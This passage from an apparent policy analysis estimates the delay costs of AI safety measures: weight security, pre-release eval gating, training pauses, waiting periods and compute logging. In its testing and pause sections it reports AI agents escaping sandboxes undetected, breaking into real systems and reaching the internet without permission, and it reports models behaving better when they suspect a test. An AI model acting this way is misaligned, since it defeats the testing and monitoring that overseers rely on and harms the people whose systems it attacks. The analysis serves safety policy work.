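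Developers still have reason to protect their weights. Harjas argues that the theft of an automated researcher would erase the American lead just when developers most needed time for safety work. Many of the same defences would hinder a model that tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's research, a danger that exists regardless of how fast rivals move.

An agreement between rivals could reduce the security they need. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers in a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Until such a regime exists, a company must decide how much to spend on protection while its rivals keep racing. The cheap measures are worth taking at almost any plausible chance of theft.

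## Testing before a model is used or released

Security can stop thieves from taking a model, but the developer has to test the model to find out whether it is safe when the developer or its customers use it. Holding the model back until it passes those tests is called eval gating. The delay may be only a few days if the model passes but months if it fails, which gives a company in a race a motive to weaken its own tests.

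### The steps of a gate

| Step | What the developer does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a danger | Decides which ability could cause serious harm | Experts' time, mostly once |
| Set a threshold | Defines the level of ability that calls for more protection | Experts' and managers' time |
| Elicit | Tries to get the model's best performance, with safeguards off and many attempts | Compute, engineers' time and most of the days |
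| Compare | Checks the results for errors and sets them against the threshold | Staff time and some days |
| Decide | Releases the model, adds protection or holds it back | Hours after a pass, weeks or months after a fail |

Thresholds are hard to turn into test scores. Anthropic sets one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Nobody can test this directly, so developers rely on indirect evidence, such as a model's answers to questions about laboratory work. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed its thresholds.

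Elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities, matters because a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, switched off the safeguards of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before testing whether it could get out of a sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) (AI learns "mental arithmetic" and can evade monitoring?) reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the model's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, and counting those refusals as failures would reduce the success rate to roughly 16 per cent. If the test's limit were 30 per cent, the model would fail with refusals excluded and pass with them counted as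 failures. The higher figure is the better guide to what the model can do, because a user may find a way round the refusals.

Testers also have to check for cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI has revised its cheating monitor several times and still treats the amount of cheating it finds as a minimum. In one case, a configuration error had made a cyberattack test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems.

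### Testing alongside development

A developer can run most tests on unfinished versions of a model while engineers prepare the final one. This takes compute and testers' time but delays nothing. Once the final version is ready, testers only need to confirm that it isn't much more capable than the one they tested. The average delay to a release is then

delay = testing time after the planned release date + (chance of failing × time needed to fix the problem).

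Suppose a set of tests takes ten days, eight of them before the planned release date. One model in 20 fails, and fixing the problem takes 60 days. The average delay is 2 + 0.05 × 60, or five days, and three of those come from the rare failure. If the company runs the same tests but releases the model regardless of the results, it cuts the average delay by three days but gives up most of the protection.

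The next table applies a ten-day gate to four releases a year, all of which pass. In the first row, the company starts no new work until each gate is over. In the other rows, at least some work continues during the tests.

| What happens during the gate | Delay to first release | Delay to fourth release | Research time lost in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other work stops | 10 days | 40 days | 40 days |
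| Nobody may use the new model, which holds up a third of research | 10 days | 20 days | 13 days |
| Only the release waits | 10 days | 10 days | None |
| Only the release waits, and eight days of tests finish beforehand | 2 days | 2 days | None |

If a developer finishes testing each model before starting work on the next, the delays add up. If a ten-day test holds up only the release, every model reaches customers ten days late, but the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next. Requiring tests before internal use causes more delay than requiring them only before release, because researchers would otherwise use the new model to build its successor.

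Under Gan's racing hurdle, a 40-day delay is worth taking alone only if it removes at least about 8 per cent of the total danger. The threshold is about 2 per cent for a ten-day delay and about 0.4 per cent for a two-day delay. A company with a lead of only a few weeks can therefore justify requiring a model to pass tests before use or release if it starts testing early, but not if it stops work to test.

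### How much time testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One person who was testing a model at the time called the change "reckless".

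A shorter testing period can reflect better tools as well as less care, since software can now run many tests that people once ran by hand. But Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper's eight sources also described fewer resources and less thorough tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI pointed to its updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing for severe dangers, but that didn't settle how long testers had. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to know what OpenAI had promised on safety and whether it had kept those promises.

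Outside testers of Anthropic's models have had little time too. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received an early version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, so Apollo had at most 12 days to test it.

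Testers sometimes cause the delay. During an AISI cyberattack test, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI reported this in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It could not resume most testing until around 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer that required those tests before using or releasing a model would have had to wait more than a month, find another tester or go ahead without the results.

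A company with a three-month lead would lose it by holding back a finished model for six months, so some shortening of testing periods since GPT-4 was inevitable. But competition is a much weaker explanation for testing periods of less than a week. Extending a one-week test to two weeks delays a release by at most seven days, and by less if testers start on an earlier version.

### How race pressure weakens a gate

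Companies under pressure rarely abolish their tests, but they can shorten them, as the Pentagon in effect did when it cut its testing office, or run them too late. Testing a model just before release protects the public from misuse, but a model that might sabotage its developer's research is dangerous as soon as staff start using it. Anthropic expects sabotage to be a concern first inside AI companies, where models could tamper with the training of later models and with the evidence about their own safety.

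Anthropic's published rules are looser for internal use than for release. It issues risk reports every three to six months rather than with each model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Anthropic may well test such models before staff use them, but outsiders might not learn the results until the model had been doing research for a month.

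A developer can also weaken a gate by keeping the threshold but changing what counts as crossing it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if capabilities advance at double the rate expected without much help from AI and AI plausibly explains much of the increase. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in speed comes close to the second condition. But that condition covers capabilities as a whole and uses the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much as its baseline, so Anthropic could defend saying either that it has met the condition or that it hasn't. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes the company's treatment of one danger from autonomous models in a section titled "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

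Competition has also changed how Anthropic makes the final decision to go ahead with a model. Until February 2026, it promised to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It can now justify going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models impose much of the risk anyway. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors, and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Otherwise the chief executive and one designated officer decide. The extra approval is a safeguard because it takes the decision away from the people who run the company from day to day, but the process still lets Anthropic go ahead for a reason that its earlier promise ruled out.

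### Models that suspect a test

Even a company that gives its testers enough time may learn less from testing than it used to. One reason is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone may be testing it. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

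A model can consider whether a situation is real, decide that it is, and act as it would have anyway, so the 96 per cent figure doesn't mean that 96 per cent of the results were worthless. The model's suspicion matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent after the researcher added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The study was a few days' work on one environment, but it suggests that a test could understate how often a model misbehaves by a factor of nearly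 five.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was wrong.

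The two findings are consistent, because Fable 5.2 was told about the benchmark's purpose as well as its existence. A model may behave better than usual if it guesses the purpose correctly and worse if it guesses wrong. Testers therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by adding a fixed margin to every score.

Anthropic looks for signs that a model is aware of being tested, even when the model doesn't write this down. Its investigators use interpretability tools on records of test conversations, and a second model judges whether the awareness shaped a real choice. It judged that this had happened in 43 per cent of the records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little idea of how the choices changed, or even whether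 they became safer. The objection is good because a reader who knows only the 43 per cent figure can't tell whether to trust the other results more or less.

Good results also prove less when a model may know it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model acts as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. In later tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage without prompting, but AISI couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they suspected a test. Apollo had the same problem with Opus 4.6. According to Ivanov, Apollo cited the model's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't assess alignment properly, so more days of the same tests might not have helped.

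Testers could get a clearer answer by keeping only the 4 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 didn't mention that it might be in a test, but they would need 25 times as many runs to get the same number of results. The remaining runs could also be unrepresentative, and the model might have identified them as possible tests without writing that down. Comparing tests with real use, as OpenAI has begun to do routinely, gives better evidence. But a developer can't make that comparison for a new model until people are using it, which is too late to decide whether to allow internal use.

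Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers now need access to a model's internal computations to detect when it is aware of being tested without saying so, and to try suppressing that awareness. A developer that grants this access reveals more about how its model works. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing group Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also recognise evaluations, so the developer's rivals face the same difficulty in testing their models.

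### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei promised to give outside testers from an organization such as METR employee-like access at Anthropic. These embedded evaluators would check the company's safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

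Embedding evaluators with the developer can shorten the testing that holds up a release. A tester who receives a model 12 days before release has to learn how it works and test it in those 12 days. An embedded evaluator already knows the model and can test earlier versions during training. Embedded evaluators can also see how the developer uses the model internally, which a test at release misses.

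Anthropic had already found that working with outsiders improves its own checks. In July it searched about 141,000 records of cyberattack tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. While gathering records for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and in it they found a fourth break-in, which had gone unnoticed since January. METR's involvement also led to a good deal of extra work, because Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records, as it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that a first scan flagged and found nothing else as serious.

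Managers and researchers have to answer evaluators' questions, arrange their access and agree on what the evaluators may publish. If this took 1 per cent of researchers' time, the company would lose about a day of progress a year, as it would with the security steps that slow research only slightly.

The loss of secrecy is harder to estimate. Suppose the evaluators learn methods that would save a rival 60 days, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that they leak them. The average loss is then 1.2 days a year. The added risk is probably small, since Anthropic already promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. A few more readers make little difference unless they also work with competitors, as METR does. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of those reports are a reasonable model for evaluators. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and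 must not disclose confidential information, but are otherwise free to publish criticism.

On these assumptions, embedded evaluators delay a company by two to three days a year, a short enough delay that the company could adopt them alone. The estimate leaves out disputes over what the evaluators may see, which can do more damage than the hours the evaluators take up.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

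In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the researchers had shared.

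The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside monitors into the company.

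The fired researchers may have disclosed something they should have kept secret, or OpenAI may have used its secrecy rules against people whose work had become inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute about how staff can work with outside evaluators. On either account, it was unclear or disputed where that work became improper disclosure.

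The case is therefore good evidence that outside access causes friction, but not that the friction is unavoidable. Staff who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less, so the company will bear the expense of outside access and learn little from it. Evaluators with access like an employee's could look at much of the material themselves instead of relying on staff to choose what to send. The company would still need to put in writing what its employees may tell the evaluators before they arrive.

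## Waiting periods and training pauses

Security work and testing delay a developer as a side effect, but a developer can also slow down on purpose. A training pause stops or postpones a model's training, usually once. A waiting period keeps each new model out of capability research for a time. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026, and Anthropic is now also trying a short waiting period.

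### The pauses of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The attack surprised OpenAI's officials, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in afterwards, concluded that the agents had been trying to get a higher test score and had no longer-term plan, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

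OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It also introduced monitoring tools meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and to stop the activity automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

Anthropic paused training of its unreleased models for several weeks after reporting two incidents in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during an AISI cyberattack test. The model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after it found evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. The company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails, according to Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized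 actions*.

In late September, OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models. The decision came hours after the company disclosed a review of several more incidents from the summer, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Slashdot in *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's internal models had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

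The two summer pauses came within weeks of each other, so neither company fell far behind the other. If Anthropic's pause lasted four weeks, it fell at most two weeks behind OpenAI. No company can count on a rival having an accident at the same time, but the episode shows that a developer can skip a precaution to save time and then lose the time anyway.

### Anthropic's November package

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a larger set of measures, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted them:

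- It delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could keep up, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable.
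- It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

This was more than investors would have expected from Mowshowitz's reading of the company's October stock-market filing.

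### How much delay each measure causes

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate each measure's effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest model to estimate how long such a period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
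|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining put off once, by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
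| 60 to 90-day wait for every model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The two sets of estimates agree well, but this is weak confirmation because they rest on the same work. Lifland's figures are medians with a wide spread. He also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A company that applied the rule only to its major new models would lose less time.

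The six-week delay looks small in the table because research continues during it. Anthropic's staff can keep developing better methods and use the chips that the training run would have occupied. When the run starts in January, it will use those methods, so the model should be better than one begun in November. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly more than two or three days, but less than a 14-day wait would cause if Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research.

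A waiting period has more effect because it recurs with every model. Research continues during each wait too, but with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research m times as fast as the old one did, and the company has to wait W days before using it. In those W days the company does work that would have taken only W/m days with the new model, so

delay per model = W × (1 − 1/m).

If m is 1.5, a 14-day wait delays the company by 4.7 days. Over six successive models, the delays add up to 28 days, or 120 days if each wait is 60 days. These inputs are only illustrative, but the totals are close to the modelled ones. The same promise causes a longer delay as AI does more of the research. A 14-day wait delays the company by about 1.3 days if the new model speeds up research by a tenth, and by seven days if it doubles the pace.

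A company with a three-month lead could keep a 14-day wait by itself and lose about a third of that lead. The 60-day version would use up the whole lead, so it makes sense that Amodei proposes it as a law for everyone.

The staff moves may set Anthropic back more than the pretraining delay. If the people it moved were a tenth of its researchers, the earlier estimates for lost staff time would put the company 7 to 16 days behind after a year, and further behind each year until it replaced them.

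### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened on the day it announced the delay. They closed up 15.9 per cent at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors did not punish the company for the announcement, which counts against the idea that a listed company can never safely be seen slowing down. A higher share price also makes it easier to raise money for chips, a private gain that would help offset the lost days.

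It is much harder to say that the delay caused the rise. Nolan reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some experts dismissed them as overblown, but on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Investors who believed the rumours would have had a reason to buy that was unrelated to caution. More than half of the day's gain came after the market opened. On the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A delay puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage if its closest rival seems likely to slow down too.

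Investors had also heard similar news before 30 November. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that the company's filing disclosed on 26 October a delay of more than a month in training a new model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to protect model weights from theft, and that the filing warned that safety measures might slow Anthropic's progress compared with competitors. If this was the same delay, the news on 30 November was mostly old, and if it was a different one, investors at least knew that Anthropic sometimes delayed training for such reasons.

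The stock had been trading for less than two weeks, so large daily movements were to be expected. Even if investors did welcome the package, its pretraining delay may set research back by two or three days. Their reaction gives little idea of how they would treat a waiting period that set it back by five months.

### When the cost is also the benefit

Engineers could greatly reduce the time a company loses to misuse classifiers without weakening the protection they give. Nobody can do the same for a pause meant to slow progress, because its benefit comes from the delay. If Anthropic found a way to do research equally fast during its 14-day waits, the waits would not slow progress. A pause that sets a company back by only two or three days gives everyone else only two or three more days to prepare.

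A company that pauses alone may delay dangerous capabilities by less than the length of its pause. Suppose it is one month ahead of its nearest rival and pauses all its work for two months. The rival reaches the dangerous capability one month later than the company would have, so the world gains one month while the company loses two months of work. If a company in second place pauses, the world may gain no time. A leader's pause probably gains a little more time than in this example, because followers learn from the leader, for example by training on its models' answers. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, which implies that a leader who slows down also slows the others somewhat.

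In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock reply that the current proposals would not add that much time. Their 126-day delay is about a third of a year. Between their two estimates, each additional day of waiting adds about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate held, a full year of delay would require a wait of about six months for every model, which no company with a lead measured in months could do alone.

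Gan's racing hurdle leads to the same conclusion in terms of risk. A wait that delays a company by four weeks is worth adopting alone only if it would remove about 5 per cent of the total danger when all three leading companies adopted it. Delay alone is unlikely to remove that much, so whether the wait is worthwhile depends almost entirely on what the company does with the time.

### Whether the package is substantial

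In an interview on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei compared recent progress to a car that can suddenly do 200 miles an hour instead of 60. He said Anthropic had chosen to drive at 90 and use the surplus to build the model in the right way (Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also uses a car analogy, in which the car is doing 90 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he had understood Amodei to be proposing slowing to 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he revised that figure to 85.

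Häggström's figure is closer to the modelling. In the scenario that Gan uses, the most dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed, and adding four weeks to it reduces the average speed by about 5 per cent. Häggström's change from 90 to 85 is a reduction of just under 6 per cent, while Amodei's change from 200 to 90 is a reduction of 55 per cent. Amodei was describing Anthropic's whole approach, including the people it has moved to safety work, but it is hard to see how the other measures could account for the difference.

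Häggström also estimates the total delay by multiplying 14 days by six further generations of Claude, which gives 84 days. He assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Since research would continue with older models, 84 days is an upper limit for six models, and he thinks six may well be too many.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because Anthropic's American rivals are so close. It is substantial for customer releases, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but it sets research back by only a few days. The effect on research matters more once AI does much of that work, because a company's position then depends mainly on the models its own staff can use.

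Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a pause is real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its chips for later training stages anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the company used a public announcement as cover. Embedded evaluators could check more reliably.

The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods, though it wants far more delay than Anthropic has offered and prefers caps on the computing power used for research. It also thinks the 14-day version lets a company practise before it needs a longer wait. This seems right, because a company that has never withheld a model from its researchers will not know which work would stop or which exceptions people would ask for.

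Häggström objects more fundamentally that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. He supports SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives the usual reply with illustrative numbers. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it and a 60 per cent chance when a rival does, stopping alone seems to make a good outcome less likely.

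The bet depends on how likely Anthropic is to win the race and how likely its example is to stop the others, and the reply leaves out both. If Anthropic would certainly win, continuing gives an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome. Stopping gives 60 per cent plus whatever it gains by persuading rivals. Even if a general halt made a good outcome certain, Anthropic would need a better than even chance of bringing one about. But if it has only a one-in-three chance of winning, continuing gives about 67 per cent, and it needs only a one-in-six chance of bringing about a halt. A company in a close race therefore gives up less by stopping than its leaders may suppose. It is doubtful that any company has even a one-in-six chance of persuading its rivals and China's developers, and this is the real disagreement between supporters and opponents of stopping.

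### Work that has to come first

The benefit of a pause can outweigh the delay if the developer uses it for safety work that could not have run alongside training. The clearest example is testing a new model before staff rely on it, since nobody can fully test a model before it is finished. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period for this testing. The developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor, who can then confirm which model the wait covers and when it began. For a set number of days after filing, the developer may use that version of the model only for safety testing. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear in large groups of agents or during very long tasks.

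Under this proposal, the developer may keep training the model during the wait. annawang decided against blocking further training because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and because better methods would accumulate during the pause, much as they do during Anthropic's pretraining delay.

Anthropic's 14-day rule restricts only research that improves capabilities, so its safety researchers can start using a new model two weeks before its capabilities researchers. A company that already requires a new model to pass ten days of tests before its researchers can use it would add only four days by adopting the rule, because the tests could run during the wait.

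After an accident, a developer also has to make repairs before it trains further or runs more agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both traced their summer incidents partly to the practice tasks they used in reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for cheating. Further training on the same tasks could have strengthened the behaviour, and running more agents without better monitoring risked another break-in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but companies needed to use the extra time for serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. OpenAI paused again only weeks later, which suggests he was right.

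Delaying pretraining to improve security reduces the risk that the model will be stolen, which a company cannot undo by improving its defences later. But pretraining can last for months, and a half-trained model is worth much less than a finished one, so engineers could do some of the security work during the run. The delay is strictly necessary only for changes that they cannot make while the cluster is in use, or that must be ready from the first day.

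The six-week delay does little to slow AI down, but it is easy to justify as a security measure because it sets the developer back only three days. For a developer with a six-month lead, that setback is worth accepting if the extra security work prevents a theft that had at least a 1.6 per cent chance of happening within the year. If the work stops only one theft in five, the yearly chance of theft has to be at least about 8 per cent, which is within the range of the earlier estimates for a leading company.

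To get this benefit, a developer should end a pause when the work is finished rather than on a fixed date. Anthropic's promise to extend its six-week delay if its progress falls short is therefore more useful than the six weeks themselves, although the company alone decides how much progress is enough.

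## Monitoring what computing power is used for

To confirm that a company is keeping a new model out of its research, an outsider needs to know what the company is using its chips for. Compute monitoring can mean that a company logs its own AI development, that a cloud provider checks the customers who rent its chips, or that outsiders verify how a developer or a country uses its chips. A company can log its own work without help and may even save time by doing so. Outside verification can use even less computing power than logging, but it mostly benefits the company's rivals.

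### Logs of a company's own work

Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI review them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by insiders (including staff and AI agents), and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It calls this goal "eyes on everything". The plan is one of Anthropic's own for models that automate AI research, so it doesn't depend on what rivals do.

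*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a suitable log for compute. Each job gets a database row listing the kind of work, user, chip type, chip-hours, model and data. One training job in the paper's example takes 96,000 chip-hours. To catch misbehaving agents, a company also has to keep transcripts of what the agents wrote and did.

Storing that text is inexpensive. If a company's agents process 10 trillion tokens a day, at four bytes per token, a year's text fills about 15 million gigabytes, less than Google DeepMind stored to train Gemma Scope. At a typical cloud price of $20 a month per thousand gigabytes, keeping it for a year costs about $3.5 million, less than 0.1 per cent of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter.

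Review takes more resources because a model has to read the logs. Suppose the agents use 10 per cent of the company's compute and the reviewing model uses a twentieth as much, or 0.5 per cent of the total. If all of that comes out of the 50 per cent used for research, the simple rule gives a delay of 2.6 days. A first scan that uses little compute, like the one in Anthropic's search for break-ins, would reduce this. If logging also takes 1 per cent of researchers' time, the company loses about another day each year.

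The company can recover much of this by finding wasted compute. If 7 per cent of its chips are idle and better records help it put a seventh of those back into use, it gains about 2.6 days. Nvidia similarly promotes its own monitoring software to data centres as a way to keep chips running reliably and efficiently.

Logs can also prevent the delays that follow an accident. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a set of records, a mistake that is less likely when all records are in one place. If logs prevented one two-week pause like OpenAI's every four years, they would save up to 3.5 days a year, so a company might well lose no time by keeping them.

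Central logs are also a tempting target for thieves, because they describe in detail how a company trains its models. An AI reviewer may miss sabotage by another AI or help hide it. Anthropic recommends controls on human insiders that would restrain even a company's chief executive, but only as an industry-wide standard.

### Checks on cloud customers

A cloud provider can check who a customer is, who owns it, where it is based and, for a very large job, what the job is for. Thresholds exempt small customers from these checks. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

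A newer American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, depends on the customer's nationality instead of the training run. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A local subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At typical efficiency, those chips would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers even customers with far too little compute to train a frontier model.

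BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued the rule to stop companies from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy (BIS, 2026). *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

A provider that voluntarily turns away suspicious customers may lose the sale to a competitor that gives them the compute anyway. While chips are scarce, the provider loses little because it can rent them to somebody else. It has more reason to relax its checks when chips are idle.

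Nvidia can do more about this than any one provider because so many providers depend on its chips. In November, Nvidia announced it was applying the remote access rule worldwide, which makes it harder for providers to compete by skipping checks. Customers can still turn to Chinese chips, on which Meituan trained an entire model.

### Finding out where chips are

Outsiders can estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers a message. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, that chip can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away,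 but cannot make it seem closer. The method is too coarse to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

In 2025, Nvidia built software that works on this principle, starting with its Blackwell chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, was optional at first and covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will require it for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls and that BIS uses the records in its audits.

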